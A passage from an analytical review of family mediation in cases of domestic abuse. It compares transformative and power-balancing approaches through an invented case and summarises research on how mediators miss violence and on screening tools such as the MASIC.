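Bush and Folger use the image to explain what they would do instead. If the lamb speaks quietly, the mediator lets him. If he decides to roar, she supports him in doing so in whatever way comes naturally to him. If he decides he will not get justice from this lion and would do better elsewhere, she supports him in leaving.

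A transformative mediator listens for any sign of hesitation. If a wife says "I suppose so" to an offer, the mediator can ask whether she wants to talk about her doubt. The wife can then explain it, keep it to herself, ask for more or stop the session. If she accepts the offer, the mediator does not question her decision, even if the terms look unjust. The mediator also does not step in just because one spouse is doing most of the talking.

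Bush and Folger claim that this leaves only a slight risk of injustice between the two people, because the usual sources of that risk are gone. Nobody has pushed the weaker party to settle, told her how to express herself, or led her to believe that the mediator can protect her at home, and she is free to leave. Bush and Folger accept her as the best judge of what is fair to her and of how far she can safely go.

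In Bush and Folger's view, a husband who decides for himself to treat his wife fairly has made a moral choice, and he may be less likely to go back on it than if a mediator had manoeuvred him into it. They also hope that people who have had this experience will carry it into the rest of their lives, though they admit there is no strong evidence for this yet.

In a 2014 assessment of their own work, Bush and Folger wrote that building people's capacity to deal with conflict "trumps" other possible goals, such as finding solutions or ensuring justice. So a critic who shows that some transformative mediations end in unjust terms must also show that the weaker party did not really make the choices that the mediator was supporting.

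### A mother gives up child support

In this invented case, Claire and Daniel are separating and have a six-year-old daughter, Ella. Before the first session, Claire told the mediator in private that Daniel had hit her twice and used to keep her bank card, but that she wanted to mediate anyway. In the first session she asked for £600 a month in child support, roughly what a court would order. Ten minutes into the second, she says she does not want any support and would like the agreement to say so. She is calm, and Daniel says that is fine with him. Claire would be giving up £86,400 over the twelve years until Ella turns eighteen.

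There are several possible explanations. Daniel may have threatened Claire in the car park, or said he would fight her for custody if she took his money. She may have found a better job and want as little to do with him as possible, or she may have worked out that he would use every payment as an excuse to ring her. A friend may have told her, wrongly, that she can ask for the money whenever she likes.

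A power-balancing mediator would slow things down. She might tell both, "I'd like to speak to each of you alone for a few minutes, as I often do when something important changes." She would see Daniel too, so that he has less reason to think Claire has complained. Alone with Claire, she would say, "Last week you asked for £600. A court would probably order about that much. What changed?" She might then tell the couple that she will not write down a figure of zero until both have seen a lawyer.

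This would work well if Claire had bad information. If she wanted to be free of Daniel, she would find it irritating, but she could explain herself and carry on. If he had threatened her, the private conversation would give her a chance to say so, but it could also put her in danger. Daniel may suspect that she has talked, and if the £600 comes back into the discussion, he may blame her for it, whatever the mediator says.

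A transformative mediator would probably keep them together. She might say to Claire, "Last week you said £600 was important to you. Today you're saying you don't want any support, and you want that in writing." Then she would wait. If Claire looked doubtful, she might add, "You stopped for a moment there. Is there more you want to say about it, or would you rather leave it?" If Claire said she was sure, the mediator would accept that and ask them both what they wanted to discuss next.

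If Claire is making a free choice, this treats her with more respect than the power-balancing mediator did, because she does not have to justify herself to a stranger. But if Daniel has threatened her, the mediator has asked about her choice in front of him, and she can hardly say she is giving up the money because she is frightened. She will say she is sure, and her answer will sound the same as if she were giving it up because she had found a better job.

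Another mediator might end the session by saying, "I'm going to stop here. I don't think mediation is the right way to settle this, and that is my decision." She would give no reason that pointed to Claire. She would then find a way to speak to Claire alone, ask whether she could get home safely, arrange for the two parties to leave at different times, and tell Claire where to find a lawyer and a domestic abuse service.

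At least no agreement sets Claire's support at zero, and she can still ask a court for it. But if she had good reasons for giving it up, the mediator has overruled her, as Daniel used to do. Daniel may also be furious about the delay and the cost of going to court. Ending the session has its own risks, even if the mediator handles it well.

Ella complicates all of this, because the money is meant for her upkeep. Susskind would probably count her as an absent party whose interests the mediator must consider. Stulberg thought that a mediator could not speak for absent people without knowing what they wanted. That argument is less convincing for Ella than it was for the population of Denver, because the mediator does not have to guess at a six-year-old's priorities to know that she needs food and clothes. Bush and Folger make the parties the judges of what is fair, but that is hard to defend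 when someone else bears the consequences.

### When fear makes the choice

Bush and Folger call the parties' ability to leave their "ultimate defense against injustice". But Claire is not really free to leave if Daniel will hurt her for walking out. The promise that she can go whenever she likes may even make the agreement look more voluntary than it was, because she seemed free to leave and stayed.

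Listening for hesitation has a similar weakness. It works for people who are unsure and would like help saying so, but even a careful mediator could miss a problem when a party shows no hesitation. Some of the women Fischer and her colleagues described had spent years hiding their reactions from their husbands, and would probably hide them from a mediator too. The wife who hopes for £500 does not hesitate either, because she thinks £450 is a good offer.

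A good reply is that Claire, like the wife who took £5,000 to avoid a beating, may be making the best decision open to her. A mediator who persuades her to ask for £600 puts her in danger for the sake of a fairer document. Claire knows more about that danger than anyone else in the room, so it seems arrogant to overrule her.

The reply is right about the danger, but it does not show that the agreement is fair. Giving a robber your wallet is usually sensible, even though the robber has no right to it. By accepting Claire's decision, the mediator may keep her safer that afternoon, but also helps Daniel turn a threat into a signed agreement. Bush and Folger give a strong reason not to urge Claire to stand up to him, but no reason to continue the session. They themselves say that people who need protection should seek it in court.

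The transformative theory also fits some of these couples badly. Bush and Pope acknowledge that theirs is one of several theories of conflict. Other theorists see conflict mainly as a struggle in which one side tries to dominate and the other resists, and look for processes that prevent or reverse the domination. Bush and Pope say that nobody can prove one theory right for every conflict or dismiss the others in advance. A mediator could therefore accept their account of Susan and Jim, the brother and sister who quarrelled over the family firm, and still think that domination better describes Claire and Daniel.

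### Evidence from the Postal Service

The main evidence for the transformative model comes from the United States Postal Service, which adopted it in 1997 for workplace disputes. A team led by Lisa Bingham studied the programme over ten years. According to Bush and Folger, most participants said the mediator had helped them clarify their goals and understand the other person, and a large majority were satisfied with the outcome. About two thirds expected a lasting improvement in the relationship. Managers said they had begun to listen more and rely less on giving orders.

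These results are encouraging about supervisors and postal workers, but they provide little evidence of whether the terms were fair, because the studies mostly recorded what people thought of the process and the result. When criticising claims that mediation in general is fair, Bush and Folger point out that the research contains no evidence of what the outcomes were or how they compared with similar cases elsewhere. Later in the same article, they cite the Postal Service research to support their claim that transformative mediation is unlikely to be unfair, though they accurately describe it as evidence of "perceived fairness".

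In their 2014 assessment, Bush and Folger also admit that most of the data are self-reports. The programme's confidentiality rules prevented researchers from watching or recording sessions, so they could not check directly whether people had become clearer and more open.

A manager has power over an employee, so the comparison with marriage has some basis. But the employee does not usually live with the manager or share children with him. Researchers studying frightened spouses would have to find out what the spouses gave up, whether they felt able to refuse, and what happened to them afterwards.

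### Gunning's activist mediator and Welsh's cooling-off period

Isabelle Gunning, a law professor, likes much of the transformative model but does not accept its neutrality. In *Know Justice, Know Peace*, Gunning (2004) argues that mediators should care whether outcomes are just. She thinks of them as peacemakers, though her students disliked the word because it suggested "wishy-washy" people who would do anything to stop a quarrel. She had in mind a more demanding peace that includes justice.

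Harper's *Mediator as Peacemaker* (2006) explains how this would work. Mediators already ask people to be honest, act in good faith and behave politely. Gunning would have them introduce equality and justice in the same way, and step in when one party has too much power. She aims to make self-determination real for the disadvantaged party, whose choices may otherwise reflect prejudices that nobody in the room has questioned.

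With Claire and Daniel, such a mediator might say at the start that any agreement should be fair to both of them and to Ella. When Claire gave up the money, the mediator could ask them both, "How does this meet what we said about fairness?" Daniel could not easily complain that the mediator had changed sides, because she had told them her standard in advance. The question also does not single Claire out. But if Daniel has threatened Claire, she will probably make up a reason why zero is fair, and he will agree with it.

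Harper supports Gunning but says she gives mediators little practical guidance. He would combine her approach with narrative mediation, which John Winslade and Gerald Monk developed from a form of family therapy. The mediator helps the parties examine the stories they tell about their conflict and the assumptions behind them, then build a more constructive story. For example, a husband who says he "lets" his wife have money might come to see that he is assuming the money is his to give.

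Bush and Folger reply that powerful people may have little patience with narrative mediation, that training in it is hard to find, and that nobody has measured its effects on social justice. Fischer and her colleagues' objection to treating abuse as conflict also applies to narrative mediators, who, like transformative ones, begin from a breakdown between two people. A man who controls his wife may be willing to discuss his story for as long as it gets him what he wants.

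Nancy Welsh, another law professor, would protect the disadvantaged party after the session. As Bush and Folger summarise her proposal, nobody would have to mediate, and the disadvantaged party could cancel an agreement without the other's consent within a set period after signing it. They call this clever but say nobody had seriously taken it up by 2012. They also note that some people would not discover the unfairness in time to cancel.

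A cooling-off period would most help people who gave in to pressure that ended with the session. The wife who settled for £450 could show the agreement to a lawyer on Monday and cancel it on Tuesday. A cooling-off period would also help someone who was worn out after three hours of argument. It would do little for Claire if Daniel has threatened her, because he would know that she had cancelled. Somebody would also have to decide which party is disadvantaged enough to have the right to cancel, which again raises the difficulty of saying who is weaker.

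### What transformative mediators teach about abuse

Bush and Folger wrote about unequal power in general, and their fullest example comes from a workplace. The clearest sign of how transformative mediators handle domestic abuse is a training session, *Domestic Violence & Transformative Practice, with Kristy Paranica* (2023). The Institute for the Study of Conflict Transformation, which Bush and Folger co-founded, ran it as a two-hour online course for family mediators. The course covered how to identify domestic violence, use a screening tool, end a mediation safely and plan for a party's safety. Participants also practised with role plays and discussed "New Ideas for Cases Involving DV – What is Possible?"

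Screening for abuse and acting on the results looks like a limit to non-intervention. A mediator who screens has decided that some facts about the parties matter whether or not the parties raise them. If she plans for someone's safety, she is concerned with what will happen after the session. And if she ends a mediation that the parties want to continue, she takes a decision about the process away from them, which Bush and Folger say a mediator should never do.

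A defender could answer that none of this has to break the rule. The mediator might use the screening tool to help a woman decide for herself whether to mediate. The mediator might end the session only at the woman's request, and "safe termination" might mean helping her to leave without provoking her husband. The Institute's outline of the course leaves open who decides. The outline also describes only one short course, not what every transformative mediator must do.

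But this answer does not help Claire if she is too frightened to ask for the session to end. The mediator must either continue because Claire says she wants to, or stop because the mediator does not believe Claire is free to say anything else. Safe termination has to include stopping without being asked if it is to protect the people who need it most. The course suggests that transformative mediators see the problem, though it does not commit them to this solution.

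They could accept it without giving up the rest of their model. They never overrule a party because they believe people grow stronger by making their own decisions. If Daniel has made Claire's decision for her by threatening her, respecting that decision does not help her. The mediator can stop the session without becoming Claire's advocate or saying what the support should be. Stulberg allowed something similar in 1981, when he said that a neutral mediator could withdraw from an agreement he found immoral.

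To decide whether to stop, the mediator must still judge whether Claire is afraid, and Bush and Folger's warnings about missing information and bias apply to that judgement too. She may assume that a woman is choosing freely because she seems confident, or that a woman cannot think for herself because her husband once hit her. If the mediator stops when Claire is choosing freely, she sends Claire to court over something Claire had already decided, but if she continues when Claire is afraid, she writes down Daniel's terms as if they were Claire's own.

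## What mediators notice and do when there is abuse

In the invented case of Claire and Daniel, the mediator knew about the violence because Claire had described it in private before the first session. If she had kept quiet, the mediator would have had much less reason to wonder why she was giving up £600 a month. Researchers can find out how often mediators are unaware of violence by asking the parties about it separately and comparing their answers with what the mediator believed.

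### A comparison in two Indiana clinics

Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting Intimate Partner Violence in Family and Divorce Mediation*, made this comparison in 61 mother-father cases at two clinics in southern Indiana. In 30 randomly chosen cases, both parents filled in a one-page questionnaire in private rooms before the mediation. The other 31 couples had only the clinics' usual screening.

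The questionnaire asked how often in the past twelve months the other parent had done particular things, such as shoving, kicking, choking or using a weapon. The mediators never saw the answers, and the parents knew this. After the mediation, each mediator wrote down whether they believed or suspected there was domestic violence in the case, answering yes, no or unsure.

These mediators took more care over abuse than many mediators do. They checked civil and criminal records, read the court file and almost always spoke to each parent alone beforehand. They asked how bad the parents' fights had been and whether they were comfortable sitting together. All had taken a 40-hour course, and each semester a researcher on partner violence and an advocate from the local women's shelter gave them further training. But most of the cases went to a law school's clinic, where the mediators were students.

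At least one parent reported physical violence in 20 of the 30 cases. In 11 of those 20, the mediators said there had been none. The mistakes went mostly in one direction, because no mediator said yes in any of the ten cases where neither parent reported violence. The researchers also compared the mediators' answers with what parents reported about control and fear:

| What at least one parent reported | Cases | Mediators said no violence | Mediators said yes | Mediators were unsure |
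|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical violence | 20 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Coercive control | 26 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Fear of the other parent | 14 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

*Where two mediators disagreed, the case counts under the answer that showed more suspicion of violence.*

The figure for coercive control is less alarming than it looks, because it includes cases where a parent reported only one controlling act, such as demanding obedience, that happened very rarely. The question the mediators answered was also about violence, so some who said no may have noticed the control. The figure for fear is more troubling. In half the cases where a parent said the other's behaviour had frightened them, the mediators believed there had been no violence.

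Seventeen fathers said the mother had been violent, and 11 mothers said the father had been, a difference that could be due to chance. But 14 mothers said they were afraid, compared with three fathers. A mediator who knew only which parent had been violent would therefore not know who was too frightened to bargain.

### Frequent violence and varied violence

To test whether mediators might miss a single shove but notice years of beatings, Ballard and colleagues weighted each act by severity (1 for a push, 3 for a kick and 5 for choking). They multiplied each weight by how often the act had happened, on a scale from 0 to 6, and added up the results. If a mother said that the father had choked her "some of the time" (3 on the scale), that added 15 points to his total.

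Higher totals did not reliably predict that a mediator would report violence, but each additional kind of violent act by a father roughly doubled the odds. The number of different kinds of violent act by a mother made no reliable difference.

The researchers were not sure why the variety of violence mattered when its frequency and severity did not. They suggest that a mother may be more likely to talk about violence that has taken many forms, or that the court file may contain more evidence of it. Frequent violence of one kind may leave no more trace than a single incident if nobody calls the police. Leaving pushes and shoves out of the analysis did not change the overall pattern, which makes it less likely that mediators were simply ignoring minor incidents.

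The finding about frequency is weaker than it sounds, because with only 30 cases and a few very high scores, the study could easily have missed a real connection. Its best estimate was that each extra point on a father's total raised the odds of detection by 7 per cent, which would nearly triple the odds over 15 points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The result for variety was the only significant one among several tests, so it needs repeating too. The study does show that mediators with good training and access to court records can miss violence that parents will report on a single sheet of paper.

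### Hearing about violence and not counting it

Some of the mediators who did not report violence had heard about it. Two mediators gave their views in 29 of the cases, and they disagreed in seven. Co-mediators at the law school clinic generally stayed together, so they had probably heard much the same things and understood them differently.

Ballard and colleagues asked mediators who were unsure to explain why. In six of the 14 explanations, mediators mentioned a protective order or an attempt to get one, and in five they said a parent had plainly told them about violence. One mediator wrote, "she told us that when they were married he had hit her before", but still ticked "unsure". Another wrote that a mother had hinted at past violence but that it "didn't seem to be a pressing issue here".

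These mediators seem to have considered only whether the violence mattered to that day's mediation. But a wife whose husband last hit her a year ago may still give in to him because of it. More sympathetically, the researchers suggest that the mediators were cautious because calling a case violent can slow the mediation and count unfairly against someone who denies the accusation, for instance by leading to supervised visits with his children.

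The researchers had expected filling in the questionnaire to prompt parents to tell their mediator about the violence, but it did not. At least one mediator reported being told of violence in six of the 30 cases with the questionnaire and in ten of the 31 without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

An earlier study of couples in marital therapy, described by the Indiana researchers, found a similar reluctance. Only 6 per cent of wives mentioned violence when they listed their main marital problems, but 44 per cent reported it when asked directly and alone, and 53 per cent on a questionnaire about particular acts. Couples who had not mentioned the violence mostly said that they did not see it as a problem, that it was irregular, or that they had come about something else.

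Nobody checked the Indiana parents' accounts. Some parents may have misremembered, but it is unlikely that many lied to gain an advantage, since they told the researchers more than they told the mediators, and only the mediators were in a position to help them. It is harder to know how far the results apply to experienced mediators elsewhere, or to richer couples, because the clinics often served people who could not afford to pay.

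### Seventeen minutes into a session

Recordings can show what happens just after somebody mentions violence. Trinder, Firth and Jenks, in *So presumably things have moved on since then?*, analysed recordings of 15 meetings about children's contact with a parent, made in four English county courts in 2004 and 2005. In meetings averaging 40 minutes, a court social worker met both parents together, usually with their lawyers present, and then reported the outcome to a judge. The researchers call this conciliation to distinguish it from mediation outside the courts, but the social worker, like a mediator, was trying to help two parents agree.

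In nine of the 15 meetings, a parent alleged harm, including domestic violence, sexual abuse, and drinking or drug use that affected the children. Nobody looked into the risk in seven of the nine. The social worker explored the allegation in depth in the other two. In both, the mother had serious drug and alcohol problems, and the court already had a welfare report on the family from an earlier application.

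Seventeen minutes into the meeting, one mother was explaining why she had given up her university course. She mentioned that her son did not want to see his father, then said this was because of "the violence". A half-second pause followed, in which the social worker could have asked what she meant. The mother then twice offered a letter from her son. The social worker replied, "I don't particularly need to". The parents went back to arguing about the course, and nobody mentioned the violence again.

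The social worker had some excuse for not asking about violence. The mother had not brought it up in the first 17 minutes, and she had just told the father not to discuss their son. She might have thought other things mattered more. But the only screening before these meetings was a very short conversation with each parent in the court corridor, mainly to check that they did not object to meeting. If the social worker did not ask about violence at this point, probably nobody would.

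Greatbatch and Dingwall (1999), in *The Marginalization of Domestic Violence in Divorce Mediation*, had found the same thing in British recordings from 1983 to 1993. When violence was alleged, the mediators stayed silent, asked about something else, treated the incident as minor or ruled it out of bounds, without saying that they disbelieved the allegation. Greatbatch and Dingwall also noticed that victims tended to raise the violence tentatively, in words that made it easy to pass over. The victims may have been testing whether they could say more, in which case a mother may take a mediator's silence to mean that she can't.

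A transformative mediator might have done better here than the social worker did. She would probably have repeated the mother's words about the violence, which would at least have shown the mother that someone had heard her. But the mediator would have done so in front of the father. If both parents had then gone back to discussing the university course, the mediator would normally have followed them, because the parties choose what to discuss.

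In American community mediation, violence could also lose its importance even when people talked about it. In *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation*, Cobb analysed 30 sessions and described a shift from the language of "rights" to that of "needs". A woman's complaint that a man had no right to hit her might become a need for calmer communication. According to Trinder and colleagues, Cobb found that mediators "domesticated" violence in 26 of the 30 sessions, partly by treating an account of it as one version of events among many. Grillo had made a similar complaint about mediators who would not let wives talk about fault.

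All these recordings are now more than twenty years old. The English courts began asking about harm on their application forms in 2005, just after Trinder and her colleagues had collected their material, so social workers there may now know more before they meet the parents. The recordings cannot establish whether an allegation was true, but they show that a mediator can hear the word "violence" and carry on as before, which a questionnaire or an interview would not have revealed.

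### Confidence, fear and the pressure to settle

More recent fieldwork suggests that the problem persists. For *Negotiating violence in family law mediation* (2021), Behounek and Hughes Miller observed mediation training and mediations, and interviewed 30 practising mediators. The mediators tended to describe themselves as professionals who could recognise abuse and knew how to mediate when it was present. In practice, they sometimes played down how serious it was so that the mediation could succeed. They had no fixed way of handling unequal power. Adapting their methods as they went helped them appear impartial but risked making the mediation unfair.

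In *Mediated Relationships*, an earlier dissertation on family mediation (Behounek, 2015), mediators sounded much less sure of themselves. They often said that they were frightened of cases with partner violence and did not know how to handle them. They tended to conflate power and violence, and had no clear procedure for either. This need not contradict the later study, since a mediator can repeat the profession's confident account of its work and still dread difficult cases.

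A mediator who treats power imbalance and violence as the same thing may choose the wrong remedy. For example, she may offer a frightened wife more time to speak when the wife needs a safe way out of the building.

Behounek also describes a formula that mediators used to organise a divorce, P.E.A.C.E., which stands for parenting plan, equitable distribution of property, alimony, child support and everything else. The formula helped mediators move couples towards an even division of property and childcare, and limited which stories the mediators let into the discussion. A wife who wanted to talk about violence would have to raise it under the parenting plan or leave it for "everything else".

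This kind of fieldwork can show how mediators come to discount abuse, but not how often they do it. Mediators may also be more careful when a sociologist is in the room, so ordinary practice may be worse than what the researchers saw.

Wanting to reach a settlement gives mediators a motive to leave violence out of the discussion. Silbey and Merry (1986), in *Mediator Settlement Strategies*, watched more than 40 mediators in 175 sessions and described four ways they moved people towards agreement. Mediators presented themselves and their programme as having authority, controlled how the session ran, controlled which issues it dealt with, and appealed to feelings and commitments that might make people want to settle. Some worked mainly as bargainers, with the court in the background, while others worked more like therapists and explored how people felt.

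None of the three programmes they watched specialised in divorce, but a mediator's control over which issues are discussed could easily affect an abused wife. A bargaining mediator may leave the violence out of the discussion because neither spouse can trade it for anything. A therapeutic mediator may discuss it at length, but as a source of bad feeling between the couple. Fischer and her colleagues thought mediators misunderstood abuse in this way. Trinder and colleagues also thought the social workers passed over allegations because they saw their job as settling cases, restoring contact and getting through the court's list.

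This gives Bush and Folger a reasonable argument that their mediators, who do not aim at settlement, should have less reason to play down anything that stands in its way. But none of these studies compared transformative mediators with others. The mediator who thought that past violence "didn't seem to be a pressing issue" may have had a narrow idea of what was relevant, rather than a wish to settle quickly.

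### How often mediators ask first

For *The Initial Mediation Session* (2022), Wissler and Hinshaw surveyed 1,065 mediators in eight US states, about a third of whom mostly handled family cases. They asked each mediator about their most recently finished case, because people remember one recent case better than their general habits. In 64 per cent of the family cases, the first session began with both parties together.

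Only 11 per cent of family mediators had screened for abuse, or had access to screening results, before the mediation, according to Feinstein (2023), in *New, Free IPV Screening Tool Can Help Ensure that Mediation is Safe*. The figure comes from *Joint Session or Caucus?* (2022), a companion article by Wissler and Hinshaw based on the same survey.

Resolution Systems Institute's *Use of Joint Session to Open Mediation Influenced by Lawyers and Geography* (2022), which summarises the companion article, reports that abuse, harassment or violence between the parties had no strong connection with whether they started in the same room. The survey therefore gives little sign that mediators adapt the format to the couple and keep people apart when there has been violence, as they often say they do. The state where the mediation took place and the presence of lawyers mattered more. Joint starts were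 most common when neither party had a lawyer, at between 88 and 95 per cent of mediations.

Even this finding depends on whether the mediators knew about the abuse. If they missed as much violence as the Indiana mediators did, the survey would have put many abused people in the group of couples with no abuse, which could hide a difference in how mediators treat the cases they recognise.

Fewer than one in five of the mediators whom Wissler and Hinshaw invited took part, and those who did may not be typical. The 11 per cent also looks very low beside a 1995 survey that Ballard and colleagues cite, in which 80 per cent of 149 mediation programmes said they screened in some way. Both figures could be right, because a court may screen couples without passing the results on to the mediator, and more than half of the family cases in the 2022 survey came from lawyers, the couples themselves or other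 sources outside the courts. Only half of the programmes in the 1995 survey said they saw each party separately and asked directly about violent acts.

Screening also seems to have kept few couples out of mediation. *Mediating when domestic violence is a factor*, an older study of American court programmes, estimated that domestic violence was present in at least half of their cases and that they excluded only about 5 per cent over safety or unequal power. Some couples in the violent cases they kept may have been able to mediate, especially if the programme changed the arrangements for them, but a programme cannot judge this without knowing a couple's history.

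### What a mediator cannot do without knowing

If Claire had said nothing about Daniel, a power-balancing mediator would have seen two calm people who agreed about child support, and would have had no reason to restrain either of them.

A transformative mediator would accept Claire's decision. If she was choosing freely, the mediator would have respected her choice, but only by luck. Bush and Folger's warning about poor information applies to this mediator too, because accepting a decision as free is also a judgement about the facts.

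The evidence therefore does not favour either camp's way of running a session. It does count against waiting for the parties to bring up violence and letting the subject drop when they mention it briefly, which mediators in either camp might do. A power-balancing mediator has a reason to look for violence because she needs to know who is weaker, but a transformative mediator is supposed to follow the parties, so she may never find out about it if she does not ask before the first session.

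A mediator who asks about abuse will sometimes believe a false accusation. Ballard and colleagues think she should generally believe people who report violence unless she finds evidence against it, because a mistake usually does little harm. The couple might sit in separate rooms, arrive and leave at different times, or bring someone to support them. At worst they would go to court, and in Indiana the mediator would not tell the judge about the accusation. None of this requires her to say what the terms should be, so a non-directive mediator could do it.

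## Screening for abuse before mediation

In a screening interview, the mediator or another member of staff speaks to each party alone before mediation starts and asks what the other has done to them. The interviewer then decides whether the couple should mediate and, if so, whether they can safely sit in the same room. Amy Applegate, who runs a family mediation clinic at Indiana University, advises in *Comprehensive Guidance for Using the Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns-Short* that the interviews be held on a separate day, preferably at least a week before negotiations. She warns that some people realise only while answering the questions that they were abused, and may be in no state to negotiate an hour later.

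### Asking about slaps instead of "abuse"

A woman may say no when asked whether her husband abuses her, but yes when asked whether he has ever slapped her. The Michigan State Court Administrative Office's *Domestic Violence Screening Protocol for Mediators of Domestic Relations Conflicts* (2023) therefore recommends asking about specific behaviour. It notes that people often play down abuse or partly blame themselves for it, because it is less frightening if they think they can control it.

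The Michigan interview opens with broad questions about what brings the person to mediation and how the couple made decisions. The interviewer asks a wife what happens when she speaks her mind to her husband, whether he has come between her and her family, and whether he has made it hard for her to get money she needed. Questions about pushing, choking, weapons and threats come later. A wife whose husband controls her without hitting her would have much more to report in answer to the earlier questions than the later ones.

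Privacy matters as much as wording. Mediators in Michigan are not allowed to send the questions home for the parties to answer. On a video call, Applegate has each person choose an emergency phrase, such as "I feel faint", to use if somebody comes into the room. On hearing it, the interviewer ends the call, or asks yes-or-no questions if the person is wearing headphones. The interviewer also promises not to share the answers with the other party or the court, but must add that she will report any child abuse the authorities do not already know about, which might lead a mother who is afraid of losing her children to say less.

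After the interviews, the mediator assesses the risk. The Indiana University Maurer School of Law's *MASIC-4 Mediator Case Evaluation* (2020), a form for mediators, lists warning signs such as stalking, access to guns, and violence that has worsened in the past year or since the couple separated. If both parties report abuse, the mediator considers whether one of them is the "primary victim", giving particular weight to threats, control, injury and fear. The form describes this choice as subjective.

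### The MASIC

*The Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns (MASIC)* (Holtzworth-Munroe, Beck and Applegate, 2010) introduces the MASIC, a free screening interview for family mediators. Longer questionnaires already existed, but mediators said they could spare only 15 to 20 minutes per person. When the researchers tried out two earlier tools together, mediators and clients found the process so long and repetitive that the researchers recruited fewer people than planned.

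The main part of the MASIC has 37 questions, each about one thing the other party may have done. The interviewer asks whether it has ever happened and, if so, how often in the past year, from never to daily. Further questions cover fear and injury.

Pokman, Rossi and colleagues (2014), in *Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns (MASIC)*, tested the interview on 391 clients of three mediation services, one in Indiana and two in Australia. The 37 questions fall into seven groups:

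| Kind of abuse | Example | Questions | Couples in which either party reported it | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological abuse | Yelling or screaming | 3 | 96% | 0.69 |
| Coercive control | Trying to control the other's activities | 14 | 96% | 0.88 |
| Threats of severe violence | Threatening to kill | 5 | 64% | 0.71 |
| Physical violence | Hitting or punching | 5 | 64% | 0.86 |
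| Severe physical violence | Choking | 4 | 29% | 0.44 |
| Sexual violence | Forcing sex | 2 | 9% | 0.47 |
| Stalking | Following or spying | 4 | 54% | 0.66 |

*The percentages cover the whole relationship and come from the 140 couples in which both parties answered.*

Internal consistency, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far people who say yes to one question in a group also say yes to the others. The MASIC as a whole scored 0.94, which is excellent. The severe violence group scored low partly because it has few questions and people rarely say yes to them. The acts it covers also don't always occur together. For example, a man who chokes his wife has not necessarily used a weapon against her. A mediator should still take a single yes to choking very seriously, but the total for that group is not a precise measure.

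Pokman and colleagues also tested whether the answers divide into seven kinds. Seven groups fit the data better than one, two or four, but no better than six groups that combined the two kinds of physical violence. They described the fit as good overall, but two of their four measures of fit were 0.83 and 0.82, below the 0.90 they cited as adequate. The seven groups are a helpful checklist for mediators, but this study does not establish that abuse comes in exactly these kinds.

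The researchers compared the answers with other signs of abuse, because a questionnaire can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. For each additional abusive behaviour reported, the odds of having been afraid of the partner rose by 29 per cent for women and 20 per cent for men. Men and women reported about the same amount of physical violence, but 46 per cent of the women had been afraid at some time, compared with 20 per cent of the men.

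People reported both fear and abuse in the same interview, so the two measures were likely to agree. Court records are more independent evidence. At the Indiana clinic, people whose partners reported more abuse also had more protective orders and relevant criminal charges against them. The correlation was only 0.28, but much abuse never reaches a court, so even a perfect questionnaire might not have matched the records closely.

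The researchers in this study did not ask anyone the questions twice to see whether their answers were stable, or give them an established questionnaire for comparison. They also left out more than 70 people who had skipped too many questions and who may have had the most to hide. They thought it was too early to set a score above which a couple should not mediate, because nobody yet knew how couples with different scores fared.

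### A trial in Washington

Rossi, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues tested whether people disclose more on the MASIC than on a more general screen in *Detection of Intimate Partner Violence and Recommendation for Joint Family Mediation* (2015). They worked with the family mediation programme of the Superior Court in Washington, D.C. A court had sent most of the 741 participants, and two thirds were parents who had never married each other. The researchers randomly assigned cases rather than individuals, so both parties in a case had the same interview. Staff interviewed 379 people with the MASIC and 362 with the court's own screen, which asked one broad question about each topic, such as "Has there been violence in your relationship?"

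On the court's screen 39 per cent of people reported violence, compared with 55 per cent on the MASIC. The results for women and men were quite different:

| Reported | Women, court's screen | Women, MASIC | Men, court's screen | Men, MASIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 52% | 59% | 25% | 51% |
| Injury | 17% | 39% | 8% | 33% |
| Fear | 21% | 48% | 13% | 32% |
| A weapon | 12% | 9% | 9% | 18% |

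Most of the extra reports of violence came from men. Perhaps many women already thought of what had happened to them as violence, while many men didn't call a slap violence until they were asked about slapping specifically. For women, the largest increase was in reports of fear, which matter more to a mediator judging whether someone can bargain freely.

Some of these differences come from what the questions covered. The court's staff asked whether people were afraid now, but the MASIC also counted anyone who had ever been afraid. The MASIC also counted scratches as injuries, whereas the court's staff asked about "serious" injury and left people to decide what that meant, and one recorded answer was a broken heart. So the trial is good evidence that mediators learn more from the MASIC than from this court's screen, but it cannot show how much of the gain comes from naming specific acts.

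Extra questions do not always make much difference. *Single Question vs Ongoing Violence Assessment Tool for Intimate Partner Violence Screening* compared one question with four among 400 women. About 10 per cent reported violence when asked the single question and 12 per cent when asked the four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But four questions are far fewer than 37, and these women were not about to negotiate with their partners.

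Rossi and colleagues then examined how the programme used the information. One officer reviewed both parties' interviews and decided whether to recommend a joint session. He did not recommend one in 63 of the 255 cases. The type of interview made no reliable difference to how often he recommended a joint session, even though parties had disclosed more on the MASIC.

To see whether the officer was choosing the right couples, the researchers counted four risk factors: violence, injury, fear and weapons. They called a case high-risk if it had three or more. By this count, 62 of the 117 cases screened with the MASIC interview were high-risk, compared with 34 of the 131 screened with the court's own screen. The officer kept 25 of the 62 and 15 of the 34 out of joint sessions. That is 21 per cent of all cases screened with the MASIC and 11 per cent of those screened without it, so the MASIC helped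 him separate more of the couples who had disclosed serious problems.

But he also approved joint sessions for the other 37 high-risk MASIC couples. This may have been less reckless than it sounds, because a push, a scratch and a moment of fear years ago were together enough to make a case high-risk. The officer never saw the researchers' count and relied on his own judgement. Fear predicted his decisions better than violence, injury or weapons did, and whether the man or the woman had reported the problem made no difference. He gave more weight to abuse at any time in the relationship, while the interviewers gave more weight to the past year. One man at one court made all the final decisions, and another officer with the same interviews might have separated many more or many fewer couples.

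### How the short version came about

The short version, the MASIC-S, has 24 scored questions. To choose them, Rossi and others on the team analysed the original MASIC with item response theory, a statistical method for working out how much each question reveals about a person. In a common form of the method, the chance that somebody says yes to a question is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the overall severity of the abuse that person has suffered, with 0 as the average. The value b is the severity at which half of people would say yes, and a is how sharply the question separates people below that level from people above it.

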